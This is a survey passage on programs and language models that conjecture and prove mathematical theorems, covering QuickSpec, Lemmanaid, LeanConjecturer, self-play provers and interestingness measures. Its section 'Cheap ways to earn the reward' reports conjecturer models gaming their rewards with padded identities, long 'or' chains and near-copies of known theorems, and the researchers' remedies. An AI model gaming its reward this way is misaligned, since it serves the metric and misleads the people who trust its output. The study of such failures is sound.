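| `rev (rev xs)` | 3 | ab | Equation: equals `xs` |
| `rev (xs ++ ys)` | 4 | cba | Kept |
| `xs ++ rev ys` | 4 | abc | Kept after another test |
| `xs ++ (ys ++ zs)` | 5 | abcde | Kept |
| `(xs ++ ys) ++ zs` | 5 | abcde | Equation: equals `xs ++ (ys ++ zs)` |
| `rev ys ++ rev xs` | 5 | cba | Equation: equals `rev (xs ++ ys)` |
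| `rev xs ++ rev ys` | 5 | Not needed | Discarded |

The term `xs ++ rev ys` at first looks the same as `xs ++ ys`, because reversing a single letter changes nothing. But when `xs` is ab and `ys` is cd, the first term gives abdc and the second gives abcd. The last term needs no test because swapping the variables in the equation just found shows that it equals `rev (ys ++ xs)`. *Quick, where is the spec?!* by Algehed gives the same three equations as QuickSpec's output for these two functions.

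A more obvious method would be to list every possible equation, test each one and remove the redundant ones. For a library of functions that lay out text on a page, Smallbone and colleagues estimate that there are about a million terms up to size 9, and so about a trillion pairs to compare. Perhaps half a million of the equations would be true, and all but about 50 of those would follow from the others.

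QuickSpec sorts terms by their values to avoid comparing them in pairs, much as the Ramanujan Machine looks up numbers in a table. It also avoids building most of the terms. Once it has found that `rev (rev xs)` equals `xs`, it never builds a larger term that contains a double reversal. It also tries each shape first with the same variable in every position. If `(xs ++ xs) ++ xs` matched no other term, there would usually be no point in testing the 27 ways of filling the three positions from three variables. This test misses commutative laws, because *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* becomes *x* + *x* = *x* + *x*, so the program tries all the variants of small terms. For the text library, QuickSpec needed 2,800 terms and seven seconds, while its predecessor ran out of memory after 20 minutes.

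The equations a program finds can be quite good. In *Automated Conjecturing in QuickSpec*, Johansson and Smallbone (2021) gave the program addition, multiplication and the greatest common divisor (gcd), and it printed 24 laws in about five seconds. Most are familiar, but a less familiar one is gcd(*xy*, *y* + *z*) = gcd(*xz*, *y* + *z*), which holds because *y* and −*z* leave the same remainder when divided by *y* + *z*.

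Smallbone and colleagues also tried QuickSpec on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which multiplication is neither commutative nor associative. QuickSpec found 13 equations, 12 of which already had names in the mathematical literature. The researchers took this as a sign that mathematicians find those 12 interesting.

Missing equations can also be informative. When the same researchers explored a set of functions for drawing pictures, an arrangement of four rotated copies did not have the rotational symmetry they expected. They traced the problem to a published definition that put one picture below another instead of above it.

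The choice of functions still matters a great deal. In the text library, QuickSpec first found that two indentations can go in either order. It could find the more useful law, that indenting by *i* and then by *j* is the same as indenting by *i* + *j*, only after the researchers added + to the list. Later, an oddly specific equation from QuickSpec led the researchers themselves to define a new function, the nesting level of a document. QuickSpec then used this function to find six new laws, including a simpler replacement for the most complicated earlier law.

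### Longer terms and conditional statements

The number of terms grows exponentially with size. With one operation, such as `++`, and three variables, there are 9 terms of size 3, 54 of size 5, 405 of size 7 and 3,402 of size 9. The number grows much faster with more functions. Smallbone and colleagues stress-tested QuickSpec with 33 functions, mostly on lists. The program took 42 minutes to explore terms up to size 7 and printed 398 equations, many of them strange combinations of unrelated functions. At size 8 it did not finish within two hours. Johansson and Smallbone put the practical limits at roughly 30 functions, or terms of about size 9.

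A program can also produce more equations than a reader can use. *Lemmanaid* (Alhessi, Einarsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) returned to the octonions with a larger set of functions. Multiplication, inverse and the number 1 gave 18 equations, half of which were in a library written by a human expert. Replacing the inverse with addition, zero, an inner product and a norm gave 87. Adding eight functions that extract an octonion's components gave 775, and adding seven constants gave nearly 10,000, of which fewer than 1% were in the human library. The rest may all be true, and none need be redundant in QuickSpec's sense, but nobody would want them.

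Conditional statements are harder to find than equations. For example, inserting two entries into a key-value table gives the same result in either order if their keys differ, but if the keys are the same, the second entry overwrites the first. Without the condition that the keys differ, QuickSpec finds only the special case where both entries have the same value.

Conditional laws are harder to find, partly because of how the program groups terms. Each term has a definite value on each input, so sorting the terms once by their values compares them all. But two terms that differ in general may agree whenever some condition holds, and each possible condition needs its own sorting. Random testing also becomes less effective. A random ordering of ten different numbers is sorted about once in 3.6 million tries, so a law about sorted lists would rarely be tested. Removing redundant conditional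 statements also takes general logical reasoning, rather than just replacing equals by equals.

QuickSpec lets the user specify a few conditions. Given the condition that two lists have equal length, it treats such a pair as a new kind of object and generates random examples. It can then search for ordinary equations about these objects and print them as conditional laws. This works well for simple conditions, but the user must again know which ones matter.

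### Hipster: proof as a filter

QuickSpec tests its equations but does not prove them. Hipster connects QuickSpec to the proof assistant Isabelle. A user names some functions, and Hipster runs QuickSpec on them and returns the equations as conjectures. As Einarsdóttir explains, the user also chooses one proof method for routine reasoning and another for hard reasoning. The routine method might only simplify expressions, while the hard one might use induction. If the routine method proves a conjecture, Hipster discards it as trivial. If only the hard method succeeds, Hipster keeps the lemma and its proof. If both fail, Hipster tries again later and leaves anything still unproved to the user.

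Trying a proof again can help because a program may find statements in the reverse of the order in which it can prove them. Among the list equations, QuickSpec finds `rev (rev xs) = xs` first because it is the smallest. But the natural proof of this equation by induction uses the law for reversing two joined lists, and the proof of that law uses associativity.

An extension called Cohipster handles infinite structures. In just under a minute, it found and proved that reflecting an infinite binary tree twice gives back the original, and that reflecting such a tree and applying a function to all its elements can be done in either order. Einarsdóttir and colleagues also passed QuickSpec's equations to Vampire, a powerful automatic prover. The combination solved more standard induction problems than any earlier system they knew of, which is good evidence that some of the equations are useful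 as well as true.

Other programs start from a given theorem and look for lemmas that would help prove it. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives an example with two definitions of list reversal. One, `rev2`, joins lists with `++`. The other, `rev1`, moves elements one at a time onto a second list, which starts empty. To prove that they agree, it helps to prove more generally that `rev1 xs ys = rev2 xs ++ ys` for any second list `ys`. Such a lemma has to be provable, useful for the main theorem and easier to prove than that theorem. A program can test usefulness before proving the lemma, by assuming it and checking whether the main proof succeeds. Having a target theorem gives the search a clear purpose that theory exploration lacks, but limits it to lemmas for theorems that somebody has already stated.

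### RoughSpec: searching by shape

Many useful laws have the same shape. Multiplication distributes over addition, and the intersection of sets distributes over union. With *F* and *G* standing for unspecified operations, both laws fit the template

*F*(*x*, *G*(*y*, *z*)) = *G*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *F*(*x*, *z*)).

RoughSpec, an extension of QuickSpec, considers only equations that fit given templates. Users can write their own templates or use a default set that includes commutativity, associativity and distributivity. With the default templates, RoughSpec found 12 laws for addition and multiplication of natural numbers in less than half a second. It can also handle much larger libraries than QuickSpec can, because it doesn't have to build every term up to a given size.

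However, RoughSpec cannot find a law whose shape nobody has included. Einarsdóttir acknowledges that its conjectures may be less novel or surprising. But recurring shapes seem to be common in practice. Einarsdóttir, Johansson and Smallbone collected more than 20,000 lemmas from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of work by experts, and found support for the idea that a program can guess many lemmas by analogy with known shapes.

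### Lemmanaid: learning the shapes

Lemmanaid uses a language model to choose the template. The model receives a list of symbols, with their types, definitions or both, and writes a statement with holes in place of the symbols. A conventional program then fills the holes with the listed symbols in every way that type-checks. In the template above, using multiplication for *F* and addition for *G* gives the distributive law, while swapping them gives a false statement. Unlike QuickSpec and RoughSpec, Lemmanaid can propose statements that are not equations, including conditional ones.

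This division of work lets the model handle only the shape of a lemma, while the conventional program makes sure the details fit. Given the correct template, the conventional program recovered the original lemma 89% of the time, compared with 67% for a small language model trained for the same task.

Alhessi and colleagues tested the whole system by measuring how many lemmas from human-written libraries it could recover, because an expert who included a lemma presumably thought it interesting or useful. They trained models on some lemmas from Isabelle's main library and the archive, and held others back for testing. Of the three test sets, one had 4,740 lemmas from the main library and another had 350 about octonions. The largest had 18,975 lemmas from 27 archive projects published in 2024, after the underlying models' training data ended.

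The main baseline was the same language model, trained to write the complete lemma instead of a template. Each model made five predictions for each target. These are the best results with the largest model they used, which had 6.7 billion parameters:

| System | Main library | 2024 projects | Octonions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmanaid | 50.0% | 28.2% | 79.1% |
| Language model alone | 40.9% | 20.0% | 61.7% |
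| QuickSpec | Not tested | Not tested | 22.8% |
| All Lemmanaid and language-model versions combined | 58.0% | 39.1% | 84.6% |

Templates clearly help, but the test is easier than writing a library from scratch, because the model receives the symbols that occur in the target lemma. Somebody working on a new theory would have to guess which symbols belong together. The recovered lemmas also tend to be short. In the main library, the median target was 91 characters long, and the median lemma that Lemmanaid recovered with a single prediction was 69.

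The result for the 2024 projects should also be read with caution, because one project, the software verification tool AutoCorres2, supplied two thirds of the lemmas. Results on mathematical projects varied widely. Two versions of Lemmanaid combined recovered 55% of the lemmas on interval analysis and 19% of those on Pick's theorem, a formula for the area of a polygon on a grid. They scored zero on 168 lemmas in actuarial mathematics, where some predictions equivalent to the targets were not counted because their notation differed.

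Lemmanaid still recovered equations more often than other statements in both of the larger test sets. Based on the counts that Alhessi and colleagues give for single predictions, it recovered about 23% of the equations and 13% of the other statements in the 2024 projects, and 39% and 30% in the main library. In the octonion set it recovered a larger share of the other statements, but there were only 88 of them.

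The number of known lemmas a program recovers is also a poor measure of the rest of its output. QuickSpec scores low partly because it deliberately leaves out equations that follow from earlier ones, which human authors often include for convenience. Lemmanaid gets no credit for a good lemma that is missing from the library.

Alhessi and colleagues therefore examined everything that one version of Lemmanaid proposed for the main library. It made 10,314 conjectures, but 5,040 of them came from one template that joined seven statements with "or" and listed them in every possible order. After removing these and other duplicates, they sorted the remaining 5,110 with an automatic prover and two programs that search for counterexamples:

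| Outcome | Conjectures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a library lemma | 1,721 | 33.7% |
| Not in the library, but proved | 1,043 | 20.4% |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 1,090 | 21.3% |
| Undecided | 1,256 | 24.6% |

Several examples concern Euler's function φ(*n*), which counts the whole numbers from 1 to *n* that share no factor with *n* except 1. Lemmanaid recovered the library's lemma that if *n* is positive and φ(*n*) = *n* − 1, then *n* is prime. It also proposed that φ(*n*) is at least 1 whenever *n* is, a small fact that is true, was not in the library, and could be either useful or clutter. Its conjecture that φ(*n*) is even for every *n* from 2 upwards is false, since φ(2) = 1. The tools could not decide whether φ(*n*) ever decreases as *n* grows, although φ(5) is 4 and φ(6) is 2. Some of the "undecided" conjectures are therefore false.

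## How do language models propose theorems and learn from trying to prove them?

Lemmanaid's language model writes only the outline of a lemma, and a separate program supplies the symbols. Larger models can write whole statements in Lean and choose their subject. They don't need a table of examples or a list of templates, because their training text contains a lot of mathematics. But their output also includes mistakes, repetitions and known results, so much of the work is filtering it.

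### LeanConjecturer

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o3 model one Mathlib file at a time, called the seed file, and asks for variations on its theorems. Models that write a complete Lean file often import libraries or cite lemmas that don't exist, so o3 writes only the statements, each beginning with `theorem` and ending with `:= by`. An ordinary program adds a line that imports all of Mathlib and copies in the seed file's context: the variables it declares, such as a topological space *X*, and the namespaces it opens so that later lines can use short names.

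The model's instructions are to write as many theorems as possible that are "similar but not identical" to those in the file. Given a file containing a single theorem, the model wrote 412 statements with these instructions. Without the request for as many as possible, it wrote only one, which Lean rejected.

Each statement then has to pass three tests:

1. Lean must accept it with `sorry` in place of a proof.
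2. The command `exact?`, which looks for an existing theorem that settles a goal immediately, must fail. The search covers Mathlib and the statements already kept from the same seed file.
3. The tactic aesop must fail to prove it.

Statements that pass the syntax and novelty tests go into a new file, which serves as the seed for the next round. The process stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if nothing new appears. These are the totals for 40 seed files:

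| Stage | Statements left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 12,289 | |
| Accepted by Lean | 10,950 | 1,339 |
| Not settled by `exact?` | 4,130 | 6,820 |
| Not proved by aesop | 3,776 | 354 |

Onda and colleagues report an average of 103.25 novel conjectures per file, which is 4,130 conjectures across 40 files, counted before the aesop test. After the test, the average is 94.4.

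Most of the statements the model wrote were already in Mathlib or followed immediately from something that was, and aesop then removed very few of the rest. The remaining 3,776 statements are not all theorems. Neither `exact?` nor aesop can prove a false statement, so any false statement that type-checks passes all three tests. Only a proof can show which statements are true, so the researchers used DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs.

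Some of the proved results come from topology. The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and its closure is the smallest closed set containing it. If a set consists of the numbers from 0 to 1, including 0 but not 1, its interior leaves out 0 and its closure adds 1. Combining the two operations gives several weaker versions of openness. A set is

- semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior,
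- pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure,
- alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior.

The interval just described is semi-open but not pre-open. The rational numbers are pre-open but not semi-open, because their closure is the whole number line and their interior is empty. One theorem from the pipeline connects the two ideas. With both definitions written out, and ⊆ standing for "lies inside", it amounts to this:

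```
theorem closure_of_preopen (A : Set X) (h : A ⊆ interior (closure A)) :
    closure A ⊆ closure (interior (closure A))
```

The closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. If *A* is pre-open, it lies inside the interior of its closure. Taking the closure of both sides shows that the closure of *A* lies inside the closure of its own interior, which is what semi-open means. Onda and colleagues say the proof is straightforward but find the connection interesting.

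Other theorems on their list are worse. One assumes that *A* is pre-open and concludes that the interior of *A* is pre-open. The assumption is unnecessary, because the interior of any set is open and every open set is pre-open, but the kernel accepts theorems with unnecessary assumptions.

The researchers also used 192 of the conjectures, all about interiors and closures, to train the DeepSeek prover by reinforcement learning. The prover makes many attempts at each statement, Lean checks them, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody removed the false conjectures first. With 128 attempts per conjecture, the results were:

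| | Successful attempts, of 24,576 | Conjectures proved at least once, of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,285 (9.3%) | 47 |
| After 10 passes | 3,657 (14.9%) | 49 |
| After 24 more passes, with 121 extra conjectures | 5,307 (21.6%) | 50 |

After training, the prover was much more reliable on statements it could already prove, but it could prove only three new ones. Of 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets that were not in the training set, it proved nine both before and after training, though its share of successful attempts rose from 26% to 30%.

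### The Conjecturing-Proving Loop

LeanConjecturer feeds statements back to the model, whether or not anyone has proved them. The same six researchers then built the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, which feeds back proofs as well, and described it in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025).

The loop starts from a short Lean file that defines semi-open, alpha-open and pre-open sets. The file calls them P1, P2 and P3 so that the model can't easily use what it learned about them in training. The o3 model proposes conjectures, and Lean filters them for syntax and novelty. The same model then has up to 16 attempts to prove each one, and gets Lean's error messages after each failure. The loop adds proved theorems and their proofs to the file, which the model reads in the next round. The model's parameters never change, so any improvement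 comes from the examples in the prompt.

For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler loop in which the model writes a theorem and its proof together. Both loops return proved theorems to the prompt, so the comparison tests only the effect of separating conjecturing from proving. They ran each loop 20 times with the same budget and checked whether it found a theorem they had chosen in advance, that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. The Conjecturing-Proving Loop found it in five runs, while the simpler loop never did, though it produced an average of 328 theorems per run compared with 106.

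A short calculation helps to explain the difference. Let *s* be the probability that the model states a given theorem, and *r* the probability that one attempt at a proof succeeds. The simpler loop finds the theorem with probability *sr*. A loop that allows *N* attempts finds it with probability

*s*(1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ).

Suppose two theorems are equally likely to come up, and the model proves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 2%. The simpler loop produces the easy theorem 25 times as often as the hard one. With 16 attempts at each, the model almost always proves the easy theorem and proves the hard one 28% of the time, so the ratio falls below four to one. The total number of theorems is lower because many attempts go to hard statements.

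To test whether the feedback helped, Kasaura and colleagues asked the model to prove all 2,123 theorems from the 20 runs again. It proved 2,106 (99%) when given the file as it stood before each theorem, and 1,935 (91%) when given only the definitions. Some of that gain may come from citing earlier theorems as lemmas rather than from learning proof techniques. The model proved the target theorem in 7 of 80 attempts with the earlier material and in none of 80 without it. This is cleaner evidence of learning, because the proof printed in the paper doesn't cite any of the earlier theorems.

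That proof is not obvious. The intersection of two semi-open sets need not be semi-open. For example, the closed intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are both semi-open, but they meet in a single point, which is not semi-open. For alpha-open sets *A* and *B*, the main step is to show that certain points have points arbitrarily close to them that lie in both interiors. The model's proof first finds a nearby point in the interior of *A* that also lies in the closure of the interior of *B*. It then finds a point close to that one that lies in both interiors.

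Olav Njåstad had already published the theorem in 1965, in a proof that the alpha-open sets form a topology. o3 probably did not remember it, because when the researchers asked the model in English to prove the statement, it judged the statement false all 16 times. This is therefore a real rediscovery of a research result, but a person had to pick it out, because nothing in the loop marked it as more important than the hundred or so other theorems in the same run. The researchers kept using o3 after stronger models appeared because GPT-5 did too well from the start for the test to work, so current models may gain less from the feedback.

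### Which statements teach a prover most?

In self-play, a conjecturer proposes statements, a prover tries to prove them, and both learn from the results. The main purpose of the conjectures is to improve the prover. The two models often start as copies of the same language model. The name comes from programs that became superhuman at Go by playing against themselves. Unlike Go, mathematics has no winner, so the designers have to decide what to reward the conjecturer for.

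Most of them reward statements of suitable difficulty. This table shows why, using invented success rates for a prover that makes 32 attempts at each statement.

| Success rate | Expected number of proofs | What the prover can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | Nothing, because it already writes these proofs every time |
| 50% | 16 | Something, since half its attempts still fail |
| 10% | 3.2 | A lot, since it has correct proofs to learn from and usually fails |
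| 0.01% | 0.003 | Almost certainly nothing, because it never finds a proof |
| 0% (a false statement) | 0 | Nothing |

Many training methods score a proof as 1 and a failure as 0, then compare each attempt's score with the average for that statement. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model doesn't change. At a success rate of 10%, each proof scores 0.9 above the average and has a strong effect. At 50%, each proof scores only 0.5 above the average, but there are five times as many proofs. By this measure, the total effect is largest at 50%. Designers usually aim for harder statements anyway, presumably because a rare kind of proof is more useful than another familiar one.

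A reward for difficulty alone would be highest for false statements, so these schemes also require the prover to succeed at least once.

### Minimo

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) applied this idea without any human mathematics beyond the axioms. Their system, Minimo, starts with a language model with random parameters, which would write gibberish on its own. So at each step, a program works out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the model chooses among them. This makes every finished conjecture meaningful, although most of the early ones are false or too hard to prove.

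The same model guides a search for proofs. When the search succeeds, the program measures difficulty by how low a probability the model assigned to the proof. It labels the least likely tenth of proofs "hard", the most likely half "trivial", and the rest "easy". The model trains on statements with these labels so that the program can later prompt it for hard ones.

At first the search proves only 10% to 20% of the conjectures, which leaves few proofs to learn from, so Minimo also learns from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo stores that statement with its proof, as though it had been the goal. One search can yield hundreds of such statements. Without them, the conjecturer soon proposed only easy statements.

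The researchers ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each in logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The prover also improved on problems it had not trained on: 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces people to Lean. Only the final version could prove that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which needs induction on *m*. These results are very elementary, but the system learned to prove them on its own, starting from the axioms.

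### STP

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, used models that already knew a good deal of mathematics. STP stands for Self-play Theorem Prover. Its conjecturer receives a theorem with a proof, plus one lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at it. The conjecturer then trains on the statement only if

- between one and eight of the attempts succeeded, a rate above zero and at most a quarter,
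- a successful proof used the given lemma,
- the statement was not among the fifth with the shortest proofs relative to their own length.

The last rule is meant to remove statements that only look complicated. Dong and Ma also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the statements the prover still can't prove, so that the conjecturer doesn't concentrate on one topic. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements it proves less than half the time.

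STP's training statements came from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems that other researchers had translated into Lean by machine. After generating 3.6 million conjectures and attempting 241 million proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the LeanWorkbook problems. The previous best method, which trained only on proofs of the given problems, had proved about 13%. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the remaining problems by hand and found that 13 could not be proved as stated, for instance because the original problem had left out an assumption. They estimated that the highest possible score was between 39% and 69%.

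A related experiment in Isabelle showed that the gain came from the conjectures, which gave the prover far more correct proofs to learn from. At one point the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the problems it had not yet solved, and 131 of them worked, about one in 19,000. But it proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

As a prover, STP is now mainly of historical interest. It solved 65.0% of miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, and 8 of the 644 undergraduate competition problems then in PutnamBench. Later in 2025, Onda and colleagues quoted figures for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 of 88.9% on miniF2F and 49 of 658 on PutnamBench.

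Several groups extended the method in 2026. *GAR* (Wang et al., 2026) trained a problem generator and a prover together, raising DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on a set of undergraduate problems from 22.6% to 25.8%. *Propose, Solve, Verify* applies the same scheme to computer programs that come with proofs of correctness. Bailey, Wen and several other researchers, including the two who wrote STP, tried to find out why self-play stops improving during long runs.

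### Cheap ways to earn the reward

A conjecturer that trains on a reward drifts towards whatever earns it most easily, and that need not be good mathematics. Minimo's final round in group theory gives an example. The conjecture with the longest proof says that for any element *g* of a group with identity *e*,

if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))).

Multiplying by *e* changes nothing, so the conclusion is the assumption with extra copies of *e*. The proof takes nine steps because the prover has to remove those copies. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't add lemmas or definitions to its library, so every proof starts from the axioms, and the easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it longer.

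STP has a filter against this, but with more training the problem returns in another form. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a prover for up to 200 rounds on 3,323 fixed target problems. When they rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty, more than 80% of its statements eventually had conclusions of the form "*P* or *Q* or *R*", nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. Such a statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so a conjecturer can surround one provable fact with irrelevant clauses, which probably lowers the success rate without making the mathematics deeper. Lemmanaid's largest batch of duplicates had the same form.

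Their remedy is a third copy of the model, the Guide. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer writes a simpler related problem. The Guide scores it for relevance to the target and for clarity, with low scores for messy conclusions and redundant assumptions. The reward is

(1 − success rate) × Guide score,

and it is zero if the prover never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. A statement with a success rate of 1 in 8 and a Guide score of 0.2, for example, earns 0.175, while one with a success rate of 1 in 2 and a score of 0.9 earns 0.45. The harder statement no longer wins automatically.

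With the Guide, the statements stayed about as short as the targets and seldom used "or". The 7-billion-parameter prover eventually solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model. The comparison is uneven because the small model's run had used 6.3 million attempts by then, while the large model had four per problem. A more useful comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets, where Bailey and colleagues estimate that self-play raises the eventual success rate by 7%. Self-play also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never solved.

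The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the Guide, the prover had more solvable problems to train on but solved fewer targets. Its estimated long-run success rate fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, which is a small difference because the estimates varied by about 1.1%. When the conjecturer also could not see the targets, self-play did no better than ordinary training, although it still produced plenty of difficult statements.

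Another option is to keep the conjecturer fixed instead of training it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems, uses a fixed language model to write variations of a hard problem. A fixed conjecturer can't learn to exploit a reward. In this experiment, using a fixed conjecturer worked better than ordinary training, but the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write, and the full system did better.

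Some training methods also make the prover write nearly the same proof on every attempt, so all eight attempts at a statement tend to succeed or fail together. The measured success rates are then nearly all 0% or 100%, and the conjecturer gets no reward to learn from.

*CompassPlay* (2026) observes that two equally hard statements can differ in what a model learns from proving them. Training on a proof changes the model's parameters in a particular direction. CompassPlay compares the direction for a new conjecture with the direction for the theorem that inspired it, which the prover has already proved. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are perpendicular.

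The conjecturer could match the original theorem by copying it, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, many differing only in variable names. A conjecturer that saw the same theorems but was rewarded for difficulty made almost no copies, so the new reward had caused the copying. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, one minus the overlap between the conjecture and the original theorem. With invented numbers, a near-copy with a cosine of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.95 now receives a reward of 0.05, while a different statement with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 receives 0.28. In later rounds, copies made up less than 0.5% of the output.

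On the same 3,323 targets, the corrected system solved 2,031 problems in 150 rounds, against 2,010 with a reward for difficulty. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Each method had only one run, so the gap of 21 problems could easily be chance. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty; a statement can be new to the conjecturer without helping the prover.

Some conjectures that are neither long nor copied are still bad because they contain an arbitrary bound or an unnecessary condition. One of STP's conjectures is that when *xⁿ* − 1 is divided by *x* − 1, the remainder is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the bound of 1 has no significance. Another sensibly generalises the sum of an infinite series by replacing one number with a variable *a*, but it requires *a* to lie between 0 and 1, even though the formula holds for every real *a*. Success rates can't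 reveal either fault. The Guide's penalty for redundant assumptions might catch the unnecessary condition, but a language model has to identify it first.

### Good exercises and useful theorems

The number of theorems a system can prove is a poor measure of how much mathematics it covers. Chen and Li (2026) make this point in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, using a model of self-play in which theorems are points in a network. Two theorems are neighbours if any prover would have nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems the conjecturer finds. Chen and Li prove that if every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially.

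Trivial variants of known theorems can multiply exponentially too, so Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover knows. Six theorems spread over two areas of the network count as more diverse knowledge than six clustered in one area, because the clustered theorems have mostly the same neighbours. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that favours this kind of spread. It addresses repetition, but a wide range of theorems can still include many that nobody needs.

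Self-play researchers can reasonably ignore that problem if all they want is a better prover. A conjecture, like a textbook exercise, can teach a technique even if nobody ever cites the result. Dong and Ma call their remainder example somewhat unusual and unlikely to appear in any dataset, but think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. Their evidence for the method was the prover's score, so they printed only three of their 3.6 million conjectures, chosen by hand.

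A library has almost the opposite needs. Any competent prover would prove a useful lemma such as 0 < *n*! on every attempt, so a reward for difficulty would be zero. The same is probably true of many folklore lemmas. Onda and colleagues exclude statements that aesop can prove from their count of non-trivial conjectures, but keep them for training.

The Guide experiment also suggests that improving a prover and generating good conjectures are only loosely connected goals. Adding the Guide replaced long chains of alternatives with short, relevant problems, but changed the estimated success rate by less than two percentage points. A prover can apparently learn a fair amount from ugly statements, so a good score is weak evidence that the conjectures it trained on are worth keeping.

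The Conjecturing-Proving Loop comes closer to showing that a model can produce mathematics that people want, because specialists had already judged its target result worth publishing. But as with Lemmanaid, testing whether the system rediscovers known results can't be used to assess the rest of its output.

Some researchers are trying to select for useful statements. MathlibLemma proposes statements for Mathlib, and others have trained models to score how interesting a theorem is. Aaron Courville of the Université de Montréal and Navin Goyal of Microsoft Research India lead a project in which one set of language models states conjectures in Lean and another tries to prove them. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's description of the project, *Towards Automated Mathematical Discovery*, they want to define interestingness in terms of utility and novelty and measure both. Novelty is fairly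 easy to check against a library, but utility is harder to measure because a new theorem has no record of use.

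## What makes a mathematical statement interesting, and can a machine judge it?

Mathematicians have often tried to say what they value in a theorem beyond truth and novelty. The number theorist G. H. Hardy argued in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that a serious theorem connects important ideas and must be general and deep. One of his examples of a fact that is neither general nor deep was that 8712 and 9801 are multiples of their reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089). The geometer William Thurston argued in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. John Conway said that a good conjecture "should be outrageous", as quoted by Colton, Bundy and Walsh in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (2000).

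A program can't calculate depth, understanding or outrageousness directly, so it needs a substitute it can compute. Every substitute people have tried gives high scores to some dull statements.

### Six criteria

Colton, the author of HR, and his co-authors compared how five discovery programs, including AM, Graffiti and HR, judged their own output. They found six criteria behind the programs' rules:

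| Criterion | Typical calculation |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the conjecture hold for every stored example? |
| Novelty | Has the program already found this statement, or a stronger one? |
| Surprise | How different are the concepts that the conjecture connects? |
| Generality | What share of the stored examples does it apply to? |
| Simplicity | How many steps did the program take to build the concepts? |
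| Usefulness | Does it help with a task that the user has set? |

Graffiti's Dalmatian rule is one test of novelty. HR has another for statements of the form "*P* and *R* together imply *Q*". It tries to prove that *P* alone implies *Q* and that *R* alone implies *Q*. If either proof succeeds, HR keeps the stronger statement and discards the original.

A user can set HR a task by sorting some examples into categories and asking for a concept that separates them. Colton and colleagues did this with the eight groups with up to six elements. HR found a number that is different for each group: the number of ways to choose elements *a*, *b* and *c* such that *ab* = *c* and *bc* = *a*. It is 8 for one of the two groups with four elements and 16 for the other.

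When HR conjectures that two concepts are equivalent, it measures how surprising the conjecture is. It lists the earlier concepts used to build each one and calculates the share used in only one of them. The conjecture that a number has an odd number of divisors exactly when it is a square scores high, because one side comes from counting divisors and the other from multiplying a number by itself.

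This measure is easy to fool. *Flood and Harvest* includes an identity that a short script generated and checked:

```
Γ(1/2)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)
```

The equation reduces to 1 + 1 = 2, although its left side uses the Gamma function, the golden ratio φ and the Riemann zeta function, none of which appear on the right. The first term on the left is 1, and so is each factor of the second term.

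It can also be unclear whether a high value of a measure is good or bad. Only one even number is prime, so the concept "even prime" has very low generality. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might discard it for that reason, while another might keep it because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only example.

HR adds up several scores for each concept, using weights that the user chooses. The next table shows a small version with two scores. Simplicity is 1 divided by the number of construction steps, starting from "*d* is a divisor of *n*". Generality is the share of the numbers from 1 to 10 that fit the concept.

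| Concept | Steps | Simplicity | Generality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Prime | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Even and prime | 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.175 |

The top-ranked concept fits every number. "Even" also scores higher than "prime" on both measures, so no positive weights could rank "prime" first. HR's users could change the weights or add other scores, such as novelty, but then they were supplying much of the judgement themselves.

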